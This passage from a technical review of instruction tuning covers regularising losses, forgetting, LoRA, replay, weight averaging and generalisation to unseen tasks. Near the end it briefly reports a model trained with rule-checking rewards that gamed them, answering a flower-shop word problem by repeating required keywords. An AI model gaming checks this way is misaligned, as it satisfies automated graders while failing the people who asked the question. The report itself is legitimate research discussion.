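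*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* tested three weights on LIMA's data:

| Model | Average on 18 tasks | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.32 | 0.01% |
| Tuned, no penalty | 48.79 | 2.58% |
| Tuned, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 48.81 | 2.58% |
| Tuned, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 48.77 | 2.44% |
| Tuned, $\lambda$ = 1 | 49.26 | 0.06% |

At the strongest setting, the model kept its older skills but almost stopped following instructions. This makes sense because a base model usually continues a question instead of answering it, and the penalty keeps the trained model close to that behavior. The paper concludes that a KL penalty can't easily solve the overfitting problem. Its results show only that none of the tested weights solved it, since the two weaker penalties changed almost nothing and the team tested no weight between 0.1 and 1.

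Daras and colleagues try to keep the benefit with a softer comparison, flattening both models' predictions before measuring the divergence. They raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a temperature $T$ of 2.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. Flattening usually brings two models' predictions closer together, and at a high enough temperature the difference almost disappears. The penalty therefore tends to leave the tuned model freer to change its top choice while still discouraging it from forgetting the less likely ones. Their method, Ambient SFT, uses this penalty for a quarter of the training batches and the usual loss for the rest, and makes training about 10% slower.

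The team compared it with other regularisers on Qwen3 1.7B, using 21,503 Dolci examples for ten epochs. L2-SP is a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, and the last column is the average relative change over eight tests:

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | TriviaQA | IFEval | Change from plain SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 37.9 | +9.0% |
| Plain SFT | 24.3 | 61.0 | 36.3 | 58.8 | – |
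| Label smoothing | 25.4 | 62.9 | 36.4 | 55.1 | −0.3% |
| NEFTune | 19.7 | 58.9 | 38.4 | 65.6 | +0.8% |
| L2-SP | 35.0 | 72.3 | 45.6 | 41.8 | +15.3% |
| KL penalty, not flattened | 35.1 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 49.2 | +17.0% |
| Ambient SFT | 40.4 | 72.3 | 43.8 | 52.3 | +20.3% |

The average in the last column favours methods that change the model least, because only one of the eight tests, IFEval, measures instruction following. Even the untuned model has a higher average than plain SFT. L2-SP scored well overall but barely taught the model to follow instructions. Every method except NEFTune did worse than plain SFT on IFEval. Daras and colleagues largely fixed this for Ambient SFT by setting a separate temperature for each of the 21 data sources, which raised its IFEval score to 58.2.

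Ten epochs is also a hard test for plain SFT. In another experiment with ten times as much data, the team trained plain SFT for two epochs and Ambient SFT for four. Ambient SFT's average advantage was only 3.4%, so training for fewer epochs on more data may give most of the benefit seen in the small experiment. On the full dataset, with two epochs for both methods, the advantage was 8.6%.

The stronger penalties limited what the model learned from reasoning data. Training Olmo 3 7B on about 22,000 long reasoning examples with plain SFT raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems from 10.6 to 39.8. The score was 9.9 with L2-SP, 36.2 with the ordinary KL penalty and 44.5 with Ambient SFT. Penalizing distance from the original model is useful only if the new skill is close to what the model already does, which apparently was not the case for long reasoning.

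### Losses that keep answers varied

Some new losses target overconfidence. GEM, introduced in the 2024 study of diversity, reduces the pressure on tokens that the model already predicts fairly well. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that it has the same gradient as a slightly altered version of the usual loss:

$$-\beta \log \frac{p(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\beta}}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

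This method calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's predictions. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and one alternative 0.2, the sharpened copy gives the correct token 0.94. The loss then pushes the model towards greater confidence less than a third as strongly as the usual loss would.

Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. With $\gamma$ set to 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 81%, so training concentrates on rarer patterns in the data. Klypa and Cherednichenko combined the two ideas in a loss they call TOFU.

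They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca with each loss and measured how much the answers to one prompt overlapped in wording, where a lower number means more variety. A language model rated quality out of 5. The results for OLMo 2 13B are typical:

| Loss | Stories, overlap | Stories, quality | Short writing tasks, overlap | Short writing tasks, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
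| Usual loss | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

λ-PR leaves well-predicted tokens out of the loss altogether. Its answers were the most varied but much worse, so low overlap is not a virtue by itself. The other three losses removed much of the repetition and cost only 0.1 or 0.2 points of quality.

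For mathematics, whether TOFU helps depends on how many attempts the model gets. On GSM8K, it raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the model's average success per attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. The fall was smaller in most of the other results. More varied answers might be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test this.

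Sampling an ordinary model's answers at a higher temperature, meaning more randomly, may give part of GEM's benefit without a new loss. In theory, a model trained with GEM until it stopped improving would make the same predictions as an ordinary model sampled this way. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that fine-tuning stops long before that point, so the two methods give different models in practice.

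Other losses weight tokens by what they are rather than by how well the model predicts them. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) uses TF-IDF, a score that is high for words common in one text but rare in others. The paper argues that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing treat all tokens alike, although models memorise some much more readily than others.

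### What recent recipes use

Dropout was normal in early instruction tuning, and T0, InstructGPT and LIMA all used it. In 2026, Daras and colleagues took their learning rate, schedule and batch size from Olmo 3, set weight decay to 0 and listed no dropout. They computed the loss only on the assistant's replies, lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training, and clipped gradients, mainly to keep training stable.

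Some recipes had already omitted weight decay by 2024, when *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* also set it to 0. Omitting it makes almost no difference at these learning rates. The paper's recipe also leaves out NEFTune, although NEFTune has been easy to use since Hugging Face added it to its popular training library in 2023. Few developers publish every setting, so one recipe can't establish what the large companies do.

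Dropout probably began to disappear with pretraining. Xue and colleagues note that GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Chinchilla and Gopher were all pretrained without it, while Meta's Galactica was an exception. Using dropout only in fine-tuning creates a mismatch with pretraining. Cobbe's team fixed this with extra pretraining, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Fine-tuning datasets have also grown, so dropout has less repetition to counteract. Olmo 3, for example, used two million examples for two epochs.

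A developer who makes ten or more passes over a few thousand examples is working in conditions much closer to those in which dropout helped Cobbe's and Xue's teams. The recent comparisons of regularisers by Daras and colleagues and by Klypa and Cherednichenko leave out dropout, so they give little guidance on whether it would still help a current model.

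## How are abilities from pretraining preserved?

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so it can damage abilities that the new examples don't use. Developers can limit the damage by lowering the learning rate, mixing in the kinds of text used in earlier training, or averaging weights. Many also use LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model. LoRA often preserves more than full fine-tuning, but recent comparisons suggest that much of this advantage depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. The evidence for mixing in earlier kinds of text is more consistent, although it comes mostly from small models.

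### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define it by comparing losses on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data. A model has forgotten if

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}, D_{\text{other}}) \gg \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{other}})$$

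where $D_{\text{other}}$ is the data for those other tasks.

Forgetting differs from overfitting, which is poor performance on new examples of the trained task. A model tuned to answer customers' questions has overfitted if it does well on the training questions but badly on new ones, and has forgotten if it answers new questions well but can no longer keep to a word limit. Many of Baseten's models had forgotten in this way while their task scores stayed high.

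Tests of general ability can detect forgetting, but an overall score can hide much of it. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) counts gains and losses separately for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After full fine-tuning on new knowledge, the model had learned to answer 191 questions from a medical exam but could no longer answer 264 others, nearly half of those it could answer before, for a net loss of only 73 questions.

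The learning rate has a large effect on forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on a public set of assistant conversations. Among versions with the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six general tests. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one update, which depends on the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current training loss.

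Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. Training takes longer at lower rates, because halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

### How LoRA restricts the change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to a large one. For a pretrained matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

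$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 64, $A$ and $B$ have 262,144 entries each. LoRA therefore trains 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3%. Most implementations initialize $B$ to zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training starts.

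In the addition, called an adapter, $A$ reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 64, and $B$ expands those 64 back to 4,096. An input can therefore vary in at least 4,032 independent directions without changing what the adapter adds. This could protect the model's handling of inputs unlike those in the new data. But the rank limits the directions of the change, not its size, so a high learning rate can still make the adapter outweigh parts of the original matrix.

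### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They used either about 110,000 programming examples or 395,000 mathematics examples, and trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. The table gives accuracy on new problems, with the number of epochs in brackets:

| Training | Programming | Mathematics |
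|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% (8) | 64.2% (4) |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% (4) | 63.4% (8) |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% (4) | 62.4% (4) |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% (4) | – |

Three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science measured forgetting. After training on the programming data, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and the rank-64 model 50.9%. After 16 epochs of mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 55.9% for the fully tuned model and 56.7% for the rank-256 model. Forgetting generally got worse with more training.

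A model that learns less will usually forget less too, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned equally well. On programming, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning and forgot less, but on mathematics full fine-tuning struck a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also tried weight decay and attention dropout (which zeroes some of the connections between positions in the text) on the programming data, and neither reduced forgetting. The result most relevant to ordinary instruction tuning comes from a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at lower ranks and forgot less after six epochs.

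Later work challenges both halves of the paper's title. In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), John Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on instruction and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning, while low-rank LoRA fell behind once the adapter ran out of capacity. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and it worked much better on the feed-forward layers than on the attention layers alone. This is good evidence that LoRA doesn't have to learn less from a dataset of moderate size, but the team didn't measure forgetting.

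In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on the same mathematics dataset as Biderman's team, but compared checkpoints from many learning rates instead of only the rate with the best task score. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the rate with the best task score for each method, they reproduced Biderman's result. Full fine-tuning can therefore also learn less and forget less if the learning rate is lower. This doesn't overturn Biderman's programming result for the 7-billion-parameter model, since Biderman's team had also found full fine-tuning slightly better on mathematics.

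Some experiments find that LoRA gives no protection against forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, the model trained with LoRA learned to answer 193 medical questions and lost the ability to answer 286, slightly more than full fine-tuning lost for about the same gain. However, the experiment used adapters only on the attention layers and the same learning rate for both methods, which suits LoRA poorly. In Baseten's experiments on customers' tasks, LoRA lowered IFEval scores about as much as full fine-tuning did.

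*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the results vary. Any weight matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. After LoRA training, the matrices contained strong directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which full fine-tuning almost never produced. The paper calls these directions intruder dimensions. LoRA models usually forgot less than fully tuned ones, even when their task accuracy was equal, but at high learning rates they developed many intruder dimensions and forgot more.

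To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%.

Intruders also built up when the team trained the older RoBERTa model on six tasks in a row, and LoRA then forgot more of the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar model. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA model's final accuracy was lower (59.5% against 64.5%), so it forgot little partly because it had learned less.

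Weak experimental controls make disagreements of this kind hard to settle. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduce LoRA or similar methods. Only seven clearly reported using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three values, and only nine reported repeating training runs. In their own more careful comparison of six such methods, LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, but they didn't include full fine-tuning.

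LoRA is therefore a reasonable default when memory or time to search for settings is limited. Developers who can test several learning rates have no strong reason to expect LoRA to preserve more of a model's pretrained abilities than full fine-tuning does.

### Mixing earlier data back in

Replay continues to train the model on earlier kinds of data alongside the new examples. This gives the model a training signal for what it should keep, which a low learning rate or LoRA does not provide. Some of InstructGPT's runs used replay with 10% pretraining text, and OPT-IML's mixture included 5%.

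Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term can be either the ordinary next-token loss on earlier text or the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' predictions on that text. A KL penalty on earlier text leaves the model much freer to learn the new task than the KL penalties tested on LIMA's data, which applied to the new answers.

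Marek and colleagues tested replay on an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used Olmo 3's instead. They also had the model write its own replay text by giving it only the marker that opens a document. It produced passages like those on the web, such as the beginning of a medical paper or a piece of Python code.

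A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting while the model still learned Verilog. Training on Olmo 3's text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model also had to learn another developer's data. The KL penalty is therefore safer for developers who don't have the original pretraining data.

Replay can't create spare capacity in a model that has none left. After Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

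The Verilog tests were multiple-choice and did not measure whether the model still followed instructions. General instruction data seems a more natural choice than web text for preserving that ability. Flipkart added public instruction examples to its in-house data, and its models' general scores did not fall.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang trained models on generic web text and then on a target dataset, varying how much generic text they replayed in the second stage. They shortened the first stage to keep the total number of updates the same. Some replay was better than none for all three target datasets. With the best share of replay, the models learned from FLAN's instruction data as well as if they had 1.87 times as much of it. The equivalent figures were 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

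These figures measure loss on the new task, so they don't show what share of old data prevents forgetting. They are evidence against the assumption that every update on old data takes away from learning the new task. OPT-IML's gains from added pretraining text are consistent with this.

### Training on answers the model would give itself

Developers can also change the new answers to ones the model already assigns a high probability. The training loss on such answers is low, so the weights need to move little. For example, if the loss per token is 1.6 on answers written by people and 0.1 on the model's own, the upper limit on forgetting per update is four times lower for the model's own answers at the same learning rate. Because this compares only upper limits, the actual difference in forgetting could be larger or smaller.

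*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews recent studies that support this idea. One found that SFT causes less forgetting when the training answers are close to what the model would currently produce. In another, Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer to a prompt and learns from the predictions of a teacher version that can also see a demonstration. This lets the model learn from the demonstration without having to copy its wording. The trained model forgot less while learning new skills. The review also cites work linking forgetting to the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. Ordinary SFT pulls the model towards the distribution of the outside answers, while reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find solutions close to the original model.

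The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues on factual questions is a rough parallel. Long training on facts a model already knew well, where the training answers were nearly the ones it would have given itself, did almost no damage to its knowledge of other facts. But the model learned less from these facts than from ones it knew only partly.

Self-generated answers are hard to compare with outside ones, mainly because a model trained on its own unfiltered answers may preserve its abilities simply by learning very little. In a fair comparison, the models would improve by the same amount on the new task, and the answers would be about equally correct and equally long. A model also can't learn from its own answers how to do something it never gets right, unless it has help such as a demonstration in the prompt. Self-generated answers are most promising where a model can already do a task some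 of the time and developers can pick out its good attempts.

### Averaging weights

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and developers can average their weights instead of using only the last one. With a checkpoint from each of $K$ epochs, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

It takes no more computing to run than a single model. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so an ensemble of eight takes about eight times as much.

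Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that averaging checkpoints can change which epoch looks best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,850 OpenAssistant conversations for six epochs and repeated the run eight times. They then averaged checkpoints within each run, with or without combining the runs into an ensemble, and adjusted the confidence of the resulting predictions. Between the first and second epochs, perplexity and next-token error each moved in opposite directions for single and averaged models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did the same between the second and third epochs.

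A team that picks the best single checkpoint before averaging may stop too early. Ranjan and colleagues found that the gain in MMLU was more than 1.5 times as large when they chose the epoch after averaging and ensembling instead of before.

They attribute the reversal to noise in the training data. In a set of images with about 40% wrong labels, their models' predictions changed much more from epoch to epoch for the mislabelled images than for the rest. Averaging cancels many of these unstable predictions and keeps the stable patterns. Conversations have similar noise, because many different words could reasonably come next.

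The language experiment used a constant learning rate, which is also where averaging helped most in the team's image experiments. Averaging may help less when the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, because later checkpoints then differ less from one another.

Developers can also average the tuned model with the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

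With $\beta$ at 0.5, a weight that training moved from 0.020 to 0.026 goes back to 0.023. For a LoRA model, this is the same as halving the adapter's contribution. A network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so the new model doesn't necessarily keep half of each ability, and developers have to test several values of $\beta$.

Moving all the weights back by the same proportion may also be unnecessary. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the intruder dimensions, they removed much of the forgetting with almost no loss in task performance. Li and colleagues restored different parts of each tuned matrix to their pretrained values. Restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting the most, on average, for all six methods they tested. Both results suggest that forgetting depends heavily on a small part of the change in the weights.

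### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of three open models. They used two instruction datasets, Anthropic-HH and TULU, and a dataset that teaches models to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task.

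OLMo-1B kept improving as a base model throughout pretraining. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall it did about as well as a version pretrained on half as many tokens. The team called this decline after longer pretraining "catastrophic overtraining".

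The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, the smaller model had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter and the larger one only about 430, so the larger model might develop the same problem with more pretraining, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

The proposed mechanism is that a model becomes more sensitive to any change in its weights as pretraining goes on. Springer and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. At first, extra pretraining improves the base model faster than its sensitivity grows, so the model is still better after the change. Eventually the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and performance after the change declines. Fine-tuning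 at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model delayed or removed the decline on some tasks but not on others.

Rofin and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on the learning rate during pretraining as well as on the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets a model settle on weights where small changes have large effects. SmolLM3 had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, which makes the two causes easier to separate. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal representations by about the same amount until the developers began lowering the rate. At that point, both the size of the shift and the amount of forgetting rose sharply.

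This evidence is a correlation from one training run, and Rofin's team acknowledges that it can't prove the cause. In Springer's experiments with small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, but the models pretrained on more tokens were still more sensitive. So the amount of pretraining, or the time spent at low learning rates, probably matters too. Experiments by Marek and colleagues suggest that limited capacity is another cause, at least in very small models.

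Most developers start from a published base model and can't change how long its pretraining lasted or how its learning rate fell. If an earlier checkpoint is available, they can compare it with the final one. The base model with the best scores may not be the best after fine-tuning.

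## How far does instruction tuning generalise to unseen tasks?

Instruction-tuned models do much better than their base models on types of task they weren't tuned on, and they improve further as the training set covers more kinds of task. They are less dependable when a familiar task has a new rule or gets harder. Part of the gain on new tasks comes from learning what an answer should look like. A 2025 paper concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but in later experiments much of that difference came from the training data and the length of training.

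### What can be new about a task

Researchers use "unseen" for several different things. Suppose a model has learned to label film reviews as positive or negative (the examples are invented):

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The example | Another film review from the same dataset |
| The dataset | Hotel reviews, again with the labels positive and negative |
| The type of task | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
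| The constraint | Labelling a film review and giving the reason in exactly eleven words |
| The difficulty | Labelling sarcastic reviews after training on plain ones |

New examples, new datasets and new types of task are progressively less similar to the training data, and they correspond roughly to the three levels of OPT-IML's evaluation. Constraints and difficulty don't fit on this scale, since a model can handle a new type of task and still miss a required word count. FLAN's held-out clusters tested new types of task. LIMA's 20 unusual prompts mixed several kinds of novelty, so their results are weak evidence about any one kind.

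### Holding out whole types of task

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) allowed a much larger test of generalisation to new task types. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, and most have sample answers, both right and wrong.

The team held 12 types of task out of training, comprising 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. The held-out types include inference, cause and effect, coreference, word analogies, keyword tagging, and judging whether a text contains the answer to a question. The team also dropped any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, because the model could otherwise have trained on the same passages for a different task. That left 757 English tasks for training, which Isonuma, Mori and Sakata count as 60 types in *Differentiable Instruction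 Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023).

Wang's team trained T5 on these tasks and named the result Tk-Instruct. At test time every model received the definition and two worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. The scores are in ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order:

| Method | Score on the 119 unseen English tasks |
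|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, untuned | 30.2 |
| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, untuned | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Tuning on other types of task doubled T5's score and closed nearly three quarters of the gap to training directly on the test tasks. Crowd workers rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is less informative, because Tk-Instruct was trained on prompts laid out exactly like the test prompts and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether InstructGPT's private data overlapped with the test.

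With a 3-billion-parameter T5, the team then varied the training set. The score rose with the number of training tasks $n$ roughly as

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log n$$

so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same amount, all the way to 757. More examples of each task stopped helping at 64. Larger models also did better at every size tested. A 770-million-parameter model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, at 48.4. A developer who wants a model to handle new types of task should therefore spend effort on collecting more kinds of task before collecting more examples of each.

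Models also do worse when instructions take a form they were not trained on. A model trained on definitions alone scored 45.0 when tested with definitions and 36.4 when tested with two examples. A model trained on two examples alone dropped from 49.3 to 22.4 when it received only a definition. A model trained on both together could use either, scoring 42.1 with a definition and 49.0 with two examples.

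Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, merged several collections, including this one, into 1,836 tasks. Most of the improvement on held-out benchmarks came with the first 282 tasks, and the rest added little. They suggested that the later tasks may not have been different enough from the earlier ones, or that tuning mainly helps a model express what it already knows. This flattening is more consistent with Wang's steady rise than it appears, because a constant gain per doubling of the number of tasks also means that each further task adds less.

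"Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models" reports results on model size that contradict FLAN's. FLAN's tuning had made a model with 8 billion parameters worse at held-out tasks. In the later paper, every tuned model improved, including a T5 with 80 million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM gained about 15 points on the paper's average of held-out benchmarks, more than the 540-billion-parameter version did.

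### Did the models learn instructions or answer formats?

A model may score higher on an unseen task without having used the instruction. Kung and Peng (2023) tested whether models use instructions in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by training 770-million-parameter T5 models on Super-NaturalInstructions with altered prompts.

One experiment reduced each task definition to the list of permitted labels, and removed the definition altogether for tasks with free-form answers. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models with full definitions, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800. In another experiment, the worked examples in the training prompts had wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but at 200, models trained with correct worked examples did slightly better.

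On classification tasks, untuned T5 gave one of the permitted labels 27% of the time and the correct one 13% of the time. After tuning on a single example per task, those figures rose to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random is correct 42.6% of the time, so learning the answer format could explain the entire gain. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52% accuracy, about nine points better than guessing.

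Format problems probably also explain much of T0's poor result in Wang's comparison. T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time on this benchmark. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose one, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. A small Tk-Instruct model scored 47.1% under the same rule.

However, neither alteration removed everything that could identify the task. Prompts without the definition still had two worked examples showing what to do, and prompts with wrong examples still had the definition. Isonuma and colleagues came closer to removing both by training a 220-million-parameter T5 with a blank in place of the instruction. They trained another with a worked example in the prompt, then tested both models with a worked example. The model trained with blanks scored about 20 on unseen tasks and the other nearly 40, although some of that difference may be because the first model had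 no worked examples in training.

Other evidence indicates that models use the content of instructions. In Wang's experiments, adding the task definition to two worked examples raised the score from 49.3 to 54.3. Kung and Peng found that wrong examples in the test prompts lowered the scores of all their models, which could not happen if the models used the examples only for format. They also tested Alpaca, which was trained on far more varied requests, and its score on free-answer tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they stripped down the definitions. The objection is therefore strongest for small models tuned on a few examples of short academic tasks, and for test scores that nobody has compared with guessing.

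The objection also overstates the contrast between learning a format and following instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that a base model can already match answers to instructions, so tuning may mostly need to teach it the right format. Kung and Peng acknowledge that they did not study how much their models understood before tuning.

### What pretraining has already covered

These splits concern only the tuning data. Super-NaturalInstructions draws on many public datasets, and its tasks have been on GitHub since 2022. Pretraining data collected from the web after that may include the task definitions, test questions and answers, a problem called benchmark contamination.

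Exact copies of test examples are easier to find in training data than translations and paraphrases, which searches for shared runs of words miss. Practice at the same kind of task is impossible to filter out, so no one can show that a type of language task is wholly new to a model trained on much of the web.

Comparing a tuned model with its base model helps control for leaked test answers, which alone can't explain a difference in their scores. But tuning could still raise the score just by getting the model to give answers that the base model had memorised but didn't produce. A gain on a contaminated test is therefore poor evidence that the tuned model can solve new problems, though it is good evidence that tuning made the model more useful.

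Researchers can reduce the risk that a model has seen the test questions in training by writing a test after training has ended, or by changing the numbers and names in an old one. Changed questions prevent the model from recalling the exact answer, but it may still be familiar with that sort of question. Basing questions on invented rules that few people would have written down reduces this familiarity too.

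### New constraints on familiar tasks

IFBench takes this last approach. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval, which has only 25 kinds of constraint. Some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 on it. One reason was that developers trained models for the benchmark. Nvidia, for example, reported making synthetic training data for Nemotron-4 from IFEval's list of constraints.

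IFBench adds 58 new and unusual constraints, such as writing every few words in French or including two statements for every question. A program checks each one. IFBench applies these constraints to 300 ordinary requests from WildChat conversations that had been held back from release.

In mid-2025, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. The gap between its two scores overstates the overfitting, because Pyatkin's team deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model with no special training for IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench too. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

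Their training experiments better separate novelty from difficulty. They trained a version of Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to supply the reward, and left out one category of IFEval's constraints at a time. Leaving out rules about letter case or format hardly changed the IFEval score. Leaving out length limits or required keywords lowered it most, so some constraints need their own training examples.

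Even the range of numbers in the training constraints affected test performance. Models trained on a separate range from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20, consistently did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the test's own range, or better.

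Training a model to follow some constraints also helps it follow others. Training on IFEval's constraints and 29 further ones, none of them from IFBench, raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. However, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, a model answered a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over. Adding a reward model's score to the reward brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30.

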